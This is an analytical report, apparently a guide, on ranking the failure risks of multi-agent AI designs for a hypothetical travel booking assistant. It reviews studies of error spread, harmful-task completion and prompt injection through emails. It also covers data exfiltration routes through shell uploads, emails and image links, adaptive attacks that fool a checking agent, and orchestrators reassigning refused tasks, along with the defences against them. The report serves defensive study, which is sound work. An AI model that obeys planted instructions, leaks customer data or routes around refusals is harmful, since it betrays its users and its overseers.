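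The condition shows whether an error reinforces itself, but not whether it reaches the final output. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ(A) is 0 and the condition can never hold. A false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last and cause a booking assistant to make a wrong booking.

It also barely distinguished the designs that Xie and colleagues tested. Their best-fitting values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the false claim once they had adopted it. With so little correction, almost any feedback is enough for an error to grow.

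In their main experiment, the researchers put a believable but outdated notice into the instructions of the first agent in six popular agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including, in some teams, agents assigned to review or test the work. This setup is close to a worst case, since language models generally give their instructions more weight than other text. The experiment tested what happens to an error once an agent trusts it, and did not measure how often such errors arise.

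In the orchestrator design, errors spread much further when they started with the orchestrator than with a specialist. In the framework LangGraph, a false claim from the orchestrator reached 100% of the agents, while one from a specialist reached 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. In a separate test, delaying the correction from the second step to the sixth increased the contaminated work done before it from one round to nearly four.

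Engineers sometimes rate central designs low for fault tolerance, while Kim and colleagues found that orchestrators reduce errors, but the two judgements concern different kinds of failure. If the orchestrator crashes, no email gets an answer until somebody restarts it, whereas a group of peers may carry on with one agent missing. Customers get wrong bookings when the orchestrator keeps running but is working from false information. The company will usually notice a crash within minutes and lose little more than time, but it may not notice the wrong bookings for weeks.

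The two failures also need different remedies. A standby orchestrator can take over after the crash, but it does not protect against a false claim if it reads the same records and runs on the same model. The company should therefore list "answers no email" and "acts on a false claim" separately.

### Harmful requests under different designs

The results are less clear-cut for attacks than for accidents. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested a single agent, three orchestrator systems and two peer systems, all running on GPT-4o, on four collections of harmful tasks. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each system completed in full, so lower is better.

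| System | Risky code (RedCode) | Injected instructions (ASB) | Web misuse (SafeArena) | Tool misuse (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Orchestrator, Magentic-One | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Orchestrator, LangGraph | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| Peers, Swarm | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| Peers, LangGraph | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

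The remaining orchestrator system, built with OpenAI's agent software, completed 69.8% of the RedCode tasks and 70.7% of the ASB tasks. This section omits its AgentHarm results because the published percentages add up to 113%.

Arora and colleagues conclude that a central coordinator is not inherently safer than a single agent. Magentic-One was worse than the single agent on two of the four task collections and better on the other two. LangGraph's orchestrator was better on all four, so the choice of framework mattered at least as much as the choice of architecture. The fairest test of architecture is to compare LangGraph's two versions, one with an orchestrator and one with peers. The orchestrator completed fewer harmful tasks on three collections, but the peers completed far fewer on the fourth, RedCode.

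Some of the differences come from how orchestrators divide the work. Magentic-One gives its specialists one small action at a time, such as opening a page or clicking a button, so a specialist can't see what the actions achieve together. In 66% of cases on SafeArena, no agent in the system objected. LangGraph assigns larger subtasks, which give a specialist enough context to recognise a harmful one. Arora and colleagues also saw orchestrators reassign a task to another specialist after the first refused it, though this was uncommon.

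Completion rates can hide why a system did no harm. On RedCode, LangGraph's orchestrator completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, even though it refused fewer (12% against 28%), because it tried and failed more often (35% against 10%). As with the weaker models in the coding experiment, failing at a harmful task is not a safety feature.

Refusals also depended on the model. On AgentHarm, LangGraph's orchestrator stopped 79% of the tasks when it ran on GPT-4o and 43% on a smaller model, Qwen3 30B. The specialists refused more often with Qwen3 30B, which made up most of the difference. On RedCode, orchestrators running on Qwen3 30B never refused, and its specialists rarely did.

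We can learn little from these numbers about the travel company's main worry, which is a stranger hiding instructions in an email. In most of the tasks, the user asks for something harmful, and the test is whether any agent refuses. ASB comes closest to testing for hidden instructions, but it adds the hostile instructions to the user's own request. Guarding against one threat also conflicts with guarding against the other. A specialist needs to know the purpose of a task to refuse a harmful one, but the more of an email it reads, the more chances a planted instruction has to influence it.

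### Keeping the reader apart from the actor

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested the privilege-separated design against text planted in emails, using the open-source agent platform OpenClaw with GPT-5 mini. A reading agent saw the emails and could only save a summary, while an acting agent could send email but saw only the summary. An attack succeeded if it got the system to send an unauthorized message, and in the hardest scenario the message also had to contain confidential budget figures.

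The study separates two safeguards that are usually used together. Isolation divides the work between two agents with different tools. Structured messages require the summary to fit a fixed format, with fields for the sender, the subject, a short account of the email and any requested actions.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
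| Structured messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from isolation. With structured messages alone, the same agent read the email and had access to the tool for sending messages. Attacks on that agent succeeded most often in the hardest scenario, at a rate of 28%, compared with none when isolation was used.

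The benefit of adding structured messages to isolation is much less certain. The evidence is two attacks that succeeded without structured messages and failed with them. If the messages made no difference, a split that uneven would still occur half the time. Zero successes in 649 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 0.5%.

The single agent's 100% results from how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks. They began with 22,899 different attack emails from a public competition, all of which had worked against older systems. Their single agent resisted 97.2% of these, and they kept only the 649 that succeeded. A model's responses vary, so the same agent would probably resist some of the 649 if it faced them again. The comparison therefore exaggerates the improvement, which Cheng and Tsao put at a factor of 323 for isolation alone.

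The selection also leaves out any attack that failed against the single agent but would have worked against two. Cheng and Tsao nevertheless divide the two successes by all 22,899 emails to get a rate of 0.009%, which assumes that none of the other 22,250 would have succeeded. Nobody wrote the emails with this design in mind, and attackers who adapt can do much better. Bowers and colleagues found that a security-checking agent caught all the malicious code at first, but missed 72% of it after they adapted the code to fool the agent.

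The reader was still easy to influence. In the full design, 63.7% of its summaries contained some of the planted material, and an automatic check for suspicious phrases recorded what it found but blocked nothing. The system was protected because the acting agent did not treat this material as an instruction. The travel company's proposed form would give stronger protection because it has no free-text field.

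The study is good evidence that separation reduces unauthorized messages, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. It did not measure how well the separated design handles ordinary email, and its attacks all had the same kind of goal. None involved sending a false but valid-looking value through the permitted channel, such as a wrong date in the form, so the company will have to write those attacks itself.

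## Judging how far, and at what cost, a failure can be mitigated

Severity and likelihood describe a design as it stands. The travel company can also add safeguards, which reduce some failures far more cheaply than others. A failure's mitigability is how far the company can reduce its likelihood or severity, and at what cost. To estimate it, the engineers ask four questions about each safeguard:

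- Does it reduce the failure's likelihood, its severity or the time until somebody notices?
- How large is the reduction?
- What does it cost in engineering, delay, computing, lost usefulness and people's attention?
- What new failures does it add?

Suppose the single agent discloses customers' records four times a year, at $5,000 each. A scan of outgoing mail that catches 95% of disclosures cuts the expected loss from $20,000 to $1,000. Running the scan costs $6,000 a year. It also holds back 500 harmless replies, which staff need 50 hours to check, at a cost of $2,000. A few customers lose their rooms while they wait, which costs another $2,000. The calculation is

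net benefit = loss before − loss after − losses from new failures − yearly cost

or $20,000 − $1,000 − $2,000 − $8,000 = $9,000 a year. The residual risk is $3,000, because it includes the rooms lost through the scan as well as the disclosures that get past it.

A safeguard can be worth buying even if it doesn't prevent any failures, because it can reduce the harm they cause. An automatic text message after every change would let customers spot a wrong date the same day. If that cut the average cost of an unwanted change from $60 to $25, it would save $17,500 a year on 500 unwanted changes. The engineers should record the saving as lower severity, not as better detection.

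### How much a safeguard reduces

Most safeguards work against only some routes to a failure. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four safeguards on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 hostile texts for each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, grouped by where the hostile text entered or what it manipulated.

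| Safeguard | User's request | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four safeguards | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

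A signature shows which agent sent a message, so it doesn't protect against a poisoned document. The 2.8% is surprisingly low even for attacks through messages, given that an agent fooled by planted text can still sign its messages correctly.

Limiting tools by role makes successful attacks less severe, because even a compromised agent could not use a tool outside its role, as Paul and Nandy found. Attack success rates don't measure most of this benefit, so the safeguard looks like the weakest when judged by them alone.

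How much a safeguard helps also depends on what is already in place. Monitoring alone cut attacks on the orchestrator's decisions from 28% to 4.5%, and adding the other three safeguards lowered the rate only to 3.4%. A company that already had monitoring would gain little against these attacks by adding them.

Signing and filtering added a modest delay of 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds and involved 15 messages. However, the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages, 29% of ordinary tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

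The exact reductions deserve little weight because the models date from 2024 and the attacks were not adapted to the safeguards. Paul and Nandy also report an overall attack success rate of 4.2% for all four safeguards, but the rates in their table average 3.2%.

### Comparing designs before and after safeguards

The travel company should compare its designs twice, first as they stand and then with the best safeguards the same budget can buy for each. Their ranking can change because a safeguard may duplicate something one design already does.

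Suppose the single agent's expected loss is $60,000 a year, half of it from unwanted changes, and the orchestrator's is $45,000. The company has $14,000 a year for safeguards, enough for the mail scan ($8,000, including staff time) and a check that compares each change with the customer's email ($6,000). The check catches 80% of the single agent's unwanted changes. The orchestrator already makes a similar check, so the new one mostly catches errors that the orchestrator already catches.

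| | Single agent | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss as it stands | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Reduction from checking changes | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Reduction from the mail scan, less new losses | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Expected loss with both safeguards | $19,000 | $22,000 |

The orchestrator is safer as it stands, but the single agent becomes the safer design once the company has paid for the safeguards. The ranking can also change if a safeguard costs more in a design with many agents or doesn't exist for that design.

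The company also needs the comparison without safeguards, because safeguards can fail or lapse. If both safeguards are off a tenth of the time, the expected losses become $23,100 for the single agent and $24,300 for the orchestrator. If they are off more than a sixth of the time, the orchestrator is again the safer choice. This matters if the engineer expects people to switch off a scan that keeps delaying replies.

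### Attack trees and the easiest path

An attack tree shows whether a safeguard prevents a failure or only closes one route to it. The harm is at the top, the objectives an attacker must achieve to cause it are on the next level, and the possible ways of achieving each objective are below that. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses these trees to assess the risks of agents.

The analysts first diagram the system's data flows. They then ask its owner how much harm it would cause if each asset, such as a database, lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rate the impact low, moderate or high. Next, they draw a tree of the paths to each serious outcome and rate the likelihood of every path. This rating depends on how well the attacker's skills match the path and how likely the attack is to succeed despite existing controls. If the match is moderate, for example,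 they rate the path high when no control impedes the attack and low when a control usually stops it.

An attacker can choose the easiest path to an objective, so each objective gets the rating of its most likely path. The harm occurs only if every objective succeeds, so the whole scenario gets the rating of its least likely objective:

scenario likelihood = min over objectives (max over paths to each objective)

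Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, each rated 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high). A score of 9 is very high, 6 is high, and 3 or 4 is moderate.

Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to a developer who runs a small online booking platform. He uses OpenClaw, the platform on which Cheng and Tsao tested privilege separation, to answer support emails and query the production database. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment. To steal other customers' records, the malicious customer must both make the agent follow the instructions and get the data out of the system.

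The agent can upload the records with a shell command, email them to the attacker, or put them in the web address of an image in a Telegram message. The developer's app then fetches the image automatically, which sends the records out. Running the agent's shell commands in a sandbox without network access blocks the upload but not the email or the image. The easiest way to send the records out is therefore as easy as before, and the risk stays at 9.

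The risk falls to 3 only if the developer also restricts who can receive email and removes links that could carry data. Even with these measures, the agent remains easy to manipulate because its job is to read customers' emails. The method rated two other scenarios the same way.

| Scenario | Safeguards | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records disclosed | None | High | High | 9 |
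| | Sandbox | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, restricted recipients and links | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted by accident | None | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | Read-only database role | Low | High | 3 |
| Database overloaded by an attacker | None | High | High | 9 |
| | Limits on queries | Low | High | 3 |

The disclosure scenario shows why the engineers should assess safeguards together. The sandbox removes none of the risk by itself, but without it the attacker could bypass the other two safeguards by uploading the data.

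In the accidental scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves out the condition about payment and cancels paid bookings as well. A read-only database role prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. The score of 3 doesn't reflect this loss of function. A read-only role would be useless for the travel company's assistant, whose job is to change bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database saves it, which lets the agent do its job but takes up that person's time.

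The impact rating in that scenario is also debatable. The study's table lists accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the scenario uses the high rating given to deliberate damage. With a moderate impact, the risk would fall from 4 to 2.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that experts assign the likelihoods, that a tree can omit attacks its analysts don't know about, and that they have demonstrated the method only on a single-agent system. They also warn that the rule for combining ratings can understate the risk from several moderate paths. For example, if three independent paths each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, but the rule counts only one path. They therefore recommend looking at all feasible paths, not just the easiest.

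The rule can also overstate risk. If a scenario requires two independent objectives to succeed, each with a 50% chance, its likelihood is 25%, but the rule rates it at 50%. The rule suits deliberate attacks better than accidents, because nobody chooses the path an accident takes, so every possible path adds to its likelihood. The travel company can use the trees to find routes that its safeguards leave open, then estimate the actual likelihoods from its tests.

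### Six ways to keep untrusted text from taking control

Privilege separation limits what an attacker can do by limiting what the agent can do, so it usually makes the agent less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six versions, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

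| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email | The ability to add a step after reading something |
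| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and another model handles the results without seeing them | Falsify the results | Planning based on what the text means |
| Code, then execute | A model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives | Falsify the data that the program uses | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
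| Context minimization | The system turns a request into a query, then removes the original request | Influence the query | Details that the query leaves out |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, and they judge the loss of usefulness case by case without measuring it. They expect fixed plans to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because what the assistant reads should seldom determine which actions it takes. An agent that explores a database loses more usefulness, because it can no longer look at one result and decide whether it needs another query.

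They consider human approval a universal precaution for sensitive actions, but it can be burdensome. Checking a proposed email is easy on a desktop computer and harder through a voice assistant, while a programmer who has to approve every command loses much of the benefit of automation. Approval also works only while people pay attention, and Microsoft's red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure.

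In these patterns the user is often a trusted person, such as an employee, and the danger comes from documents that the agent reads. But the travel company's customers send their requests by email, so the same text is both the user's instruction and untrusted material. A planner that read the whole email before settling on its actions would already have read any instruction planted in it. The company's short form avoids this because, like an action selector, it permits only a few changes and no free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend giving a booking assistant no more access than its user has, and they don't expect this to make it less useful.

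### What separation costs in completed tasks

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known system that writes a program first. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a customer a hotel's cancellation rules. One model, which sees only the employee's request, writes a program that fetches the hotel's web page, has a second model extract the rules, and emails them to the customer. The second model has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block forbidden uses, such as sending private data to an outsider. Text planted on the page could falsify the rules, but it could not make the program send a second email.

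*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an unprotected agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate to zero but also reduced task completion to 30.9%. Hu and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own design, and they gave CaMeL three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten. They put CaMeL's original completion rate at about 35%, so having fewer attempts explains only a small part of the loss.

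CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks in an orchestrator design. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Most of the failed tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after seeing some data. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL has to follow its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a less obvious failure. When a specialist could not find data for the requested period, it sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued with the wrong data. For the travel company, this could mean quoting Sunday's price for a Saturday stay, so the engineers should include this failure when they assess the safeguard.

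A multi-agent system can still be vulnerable to prompt injection when CaMeL protects every agent in it. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their programs, but the orchestrator included the retrieved text in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email.

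Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Compared with CaMeL on each agent, multi-CaMeL lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL works only where agents form a hierarchy. Extending its guarantee to peers that exchange messages freely remains an open problem, so a peer design could not simply adopt the same protection when architectures are compared with safeguards in place.

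How much CaMeL reduces successful attacks also depends on the model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. A test using only these attacks would therefore show no benefit from protecting GPT-5.5 with CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the model may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

### Attempts to lower the price

Several 2026 designs let the agent react to what it reads while restricting what can reach the part that acts. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a main agent creates a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw output and returns only values in a fixed format. On AgentDojo, the full system completed 64.36% of tasks, compared with 63.54% for an unprotected agent. Attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time with isolation alone and 0.78% with additional checks. Wen and colleagues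 argue that isolation can also help with ordinary work because it keeps irrelevant text out of the main agent's memory.

Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, has one agent that reads everything but cannot act and another that acts but sees only short hints from the first. On AgentDojo, where hints could be up to 200 characters long, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, one percentage point more than the unprotected agent. It completed more of the travel tasks than the unprotected agent (55% versus 40%) but fewer of the messaging tasks (66.7% versus 90.5%), although each group had only about 20 tasks.

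Hints give the agent some of the information that stricter separation withholds. In Hu and colleagues' tests on software repairs, an agent that received nothing from the reader completed no tasks, while Twin Agent with 100-character hints completed 62.5%. Longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack. With 100-character hints, each repair cost about twice as much as with an unprotected agent.

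Defences tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are. Twin Agent stopped all the fixed attacks on software repairs, but when Hu and colleagues wrote attacks targeting its hint system, 4.7% succeeded. Twin Agent also offers no formal guarantee, unlike CaMeL.

Two access-control systems also lost some usefulness. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports 68.29% correct results with its controls and 72.97% without them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 points on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. A simulated person takes no time and never gets tired, so this loss does not include the time and attention a real person would spend.

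| Design | Test | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | −31.0 |
| CaMeL, average of five models | Industrial maintenance | −21.6 |
| CaMeL, two strongest models | Industrial maintenance | −13.4 |
| *Bounded Agents* | AgentDojo | −8.6 |
| *Taming Various Privilege Escalation* | API-Bank, a test of tool use | −4.7 |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo | +0.8 |
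| Twin Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | +1.0 |

Only the CaMeL and Twin Agent results with Gemini 2.5 Flash are directly comparable, because the others come from different models or tasks. The designs also offer different levels of protection. Still, the table suggests that separation need not halve an agent's usefulness, especially with a strong model.

The travel company can express lost usefulness in dollars. If completion fell by 13.4 percentage points and staff handled those cases, they would have 13,400 more emails to answer each year. At six minutes each and $40 an hour, this would cost $53,600, almost as much as the single agent's entire expected loss of $60,000. If the short form sent only 5% of emails to staff, the cost would be $20,000. The company should measure this share on its own mail, because completion probably falls much less on a narrow task such as changing a hotel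 date than on a benchmark of varied office work. It should also check whether the assistant reports the requests it cannot handle, because an unreported request is a new failure as well as extra work.

### What is cheap at design time and expensive later

Microsoft advises building three things into an agent system from the start: verified identities for agents, checks on where tools come from, and an inventory of every component the system uses. It says adding them after deployment costs substantially more, but gives no figures.

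In the orchestrator design, for example, if agents identify themselves only by name, adding verified identities later means changing every agent that sends or receives messages, then testing the connections again. Records of where information came from are even harder to add later. If an assistant has stored a year of notes without recording who wrote them, the company can't reliably separate the notes that came from staff from those that came from a stranger's email. It may have to discard the notes or treat them all as untrusted.

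Safeguards at the edges of a system are usually easier to add. A database administrator can set a time limit on queries without changing the agents, and an email server can restrict recipients regardless of the system's design. The company can more safely postpone these safeguards, as long as it adds them before the assistant handles real bookings.

Suppose recording the source of every piece of information costs $10,000 if the engineers do it now and $40,000 if they do it in two years. Ignoring interest and losses in the meantime, doing it now is cheaper on average if the chance that the company will need it is more than one in four.

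Retrofit costs can also distort a comparison between an existing design and a new one. If the company's current single agent needs the $40,000 retrofit and a new privilege-separated system needs only $10,000 for the same feature, an equal budget buys more protection for the new system. This difference matters to a company deciding whether to replace its current agent, but a company starting from nothing might pay $10,000 with either design, so it should leave the retrofit cost out of its comparison.

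## Turning the ratings into a ranking

Once the travel company has estimated severity, likelihood and the effect of safeguards, it needs a rule for combining them. The company has to decide which failures to fix first within a design and which design to build, and a rule that works for the first decision can lead to the wrong choice in the second.

Two failures from one design's list, with invented figures, are enough to show how the rules differ.

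| | Customer database published | Stay moved to the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Cost each time | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Frequency | Once in 50 years | 50 times a year |
| Severity score | 10 | 4 |
| Occurrence score | 2 | 5 |
| Detection score | 2 | 3 |

The frequencies include only failures that get past the company's checks. The scores run from 1 to 10, as in a traditional FMEA, and a high detection score means a failure is hard to catch.

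### The risk priority number

The risk priority number is the product of the three scores. The published database gets 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and the wrong date gets 4 × 5 × 3 = 60, so the company would deal with wrong dates first, even though the published database costs an average of $20,000 a year and wrong dates cost $5,000.

Putting the lesser harm first is sometimes right. If the assistant got 500 dates wrong each year, the errors would cost $50,000 and belong at the top. But an occurrence score of 5 could cover both 50 and 500 errors a year, so the product of the scores can't show which order is right.

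The underlying problem is that the scores, like plain severity labels, only put failures in order. The company could just as well number its ten severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, which would keep them in the same order. The database would then score 512 × 2 × 2 = 2,048 and the wrong date 8 × 5 × 3 = 120, reversing their ranking without any new information about either failure.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) lists several related flaws, including gaps in the scale and uneven sensitivity. The scale runs from 1 to 1,000, but the product can take only 120 different values, with none between 900 and 1,000. Lowering severity by one point reduces the database's number by 4 and the wrong date's by 15.

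Very different failures can also have the same product. Quality Digest (2020) compares a manufacturing fault that scores 10, 8 and 3 with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, but a defective part that slips through can kill the customer in the first case and only annoy him in the second. The older car-industry method partly allowed for this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, so a careful team would have looked at the published database anyway.

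Some customers require their suppliers to act on every failure that scores above a fixed threshold, often 100. Neither of the travel company's failures would reach it. The score is good enough to start a discussion about repairs within one design, but a company that already has failure rates and costs gains nothing by converting them into scores.

### Action Priority

In 2019 AIAG and VDA, the car industry's standards bodies in the United States and Germany, replaced the risk priority number in a joint handbook. Suppliers to both countries' carmakers had been using two sets of rating tables, which caused some confusion, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The handbook revised the scales for all three scores and replaced their product with a table called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019).

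The table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores. It gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) reproduces the table and explains what each priority requires. The team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate if the priority is high, should do so if it is medium, and may do so if it is low.

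Action Priority breaks the worst of the ties that come from multiplying scores. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares a failure scored 10, 6 and 2 with one scored 2, 6 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 120, but Action Priority ranks the first failure, which is life-threatening, as high priority and the second, which is barely noticeable, as low.

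It does not correct the travel company's ranking, however, because both failures come out low. The relevant parts of the table show why.

| Detection score | Severity 9–10, occurrence 2–3 | Severity 4–6, occurrence 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Low | Low |
| 5–6 | Medium | Low |
| 7–10 | High | Medium |

The priority of the published database depends on how confident the team is in its detection. If the mail scan deserves a detection rating of 7 instead of 2, the priority rises from low to high. The handbook recommends that managers review high- and medium-priority failures with a severity of 9 or 10. At low priority, the database failure would not get that review, although the older rule for severe failures would have covered it.

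Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of scores to see whether the new table saves work. About 32% had a high priority, 21% a medium and 47% a low one. A team that acted on every high and medium priority would address 5,275 failures, about as many as the 5,141 with a risk priority number of at least 100. The two groups differ somewhat, since 13% of the low-priority failures had numbers of 100 or more and 8% of the high-priority ones had numbers below 100. Unlike in real ratings, every score from 1 to 10 was equally common in the simulation.

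Action Priority suits a team that has to decide which failures in one design need a documented response. Both Barsalou and Anackovski et al. stress that it ranks the need for action rather than the size of the risk. It does not order the failures within each group. Anyone who uses it should take the table from the handbook itself, because the versions in the two papers differ. For mild but very frequent failures that are hard to detect, Barsalou's version gives a medium rating and the other gives a low one.

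### Risk matrices and what Cox found

A risk matrix has a column for each severity category and a row for each likelihood category, and every cell has a priority, usually shown as a colour. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compares these priorities with risk calculated as frequency times severity. It finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can put very different risks in the same cell and give the smaller of two risks the higher priority.

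Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The frequent leak gets a medium priority because an ounce counts as negligible, while the weekly leak gets a high priority because ten pounds counts as marginal or critical. But the frequent leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the weekly leak. The matrix still ranks the weekly leak higher because the top frequency category has no upper limit.

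Cox's most serious result is that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when the frequency of hazards falls as their severity rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives an example with a four-cell matrix. Severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as low below 0.5 and high above it. A hazard is low priority if both are low, high priority if both are high, and medium priority if one is low and the other high. Suppose severity and frequency always add up to 0.75.

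| Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every low-priority hazard has a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, and the product of its severity and likelihood is at least 0.125. Every medium-priority hazard has a product below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a medium and a low hazard in the wrong order. Tossing a coin would get half of these pairs right on average.

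Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, perhaps most, situations where people use matrices, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes them rare. AI agents' failures are likely to follow it too if, as Pan and colleagues observe, most are benign and a few are catastrophic.

Choosing the colours more carefully solves only part of the problem. If the company requires only that every red failure carry more risk than every green one, then no red cell can share an edge with a green one, and no cell in the lowest likelihood row can be red. That row includes likelihoods so close to zero that even a million-dollar loss carries almost no risk. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) gives the proof. Cox adds two more conditions. A small increase in both severity and likelihood should not turn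 green directly into red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as a grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions, with the bottom row and left column green, the top right cell red and the other three yellow.

Both of the travel company's failures would be green, the database failure because it is so rare and the wrong date because it is so mild. Many people would refuse to colour a million-dollar loss green, perhaps with good reason. But if they colour it red, the cell reflects how they feel about catastrophes as well as the size of the risk. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that the colours are meaningless unless they come from the person making the decision.

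### When a matrix is good enough

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using a matrix first to sort issues coarsely and find those that deserve closer study, and later to decide which level of management has to accept each one. Non-specialists can read a matrix at a glance. The ministry warns, though, that experts who know the grid may choose ratings that put an issue in a less conspicuous cell. The travel company can avoid this by collecting the ratings before anyone sees the matrix's colours.

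The best defence of matrices applies to those with logarithmic categories. If each category stands for ten times as much as the one below, adding the category numbers is the same as multiplying the quantities, because

log(frequency × severity) = log(frequency) + log(severity)

The International Maritime Organization's guidelines for ships use a matrix of this kind. The travel company's severity levels already rise tenfold at each step, with level 2 at $100 and level 6 at $1 million. It could number its frequencies the same way, from 1 for once a century to 5 for a hundred times a year, and round each failure to the nearest level. The database then scores 6 + 1 = 7, and the wrong date scores 2 + 5 = 7.

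Both failures total 7, which stands for about $10,000 a year, although the true figures are $20,000 and $5,000. A tie is reasonable for such a coarse tool. The ministry points out that when each step on both axes is a tenfold increase, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100. A one-point gap between two failures may come from rounding, but rounding alone can't have put them in the wrong order if the gap is two points or more.

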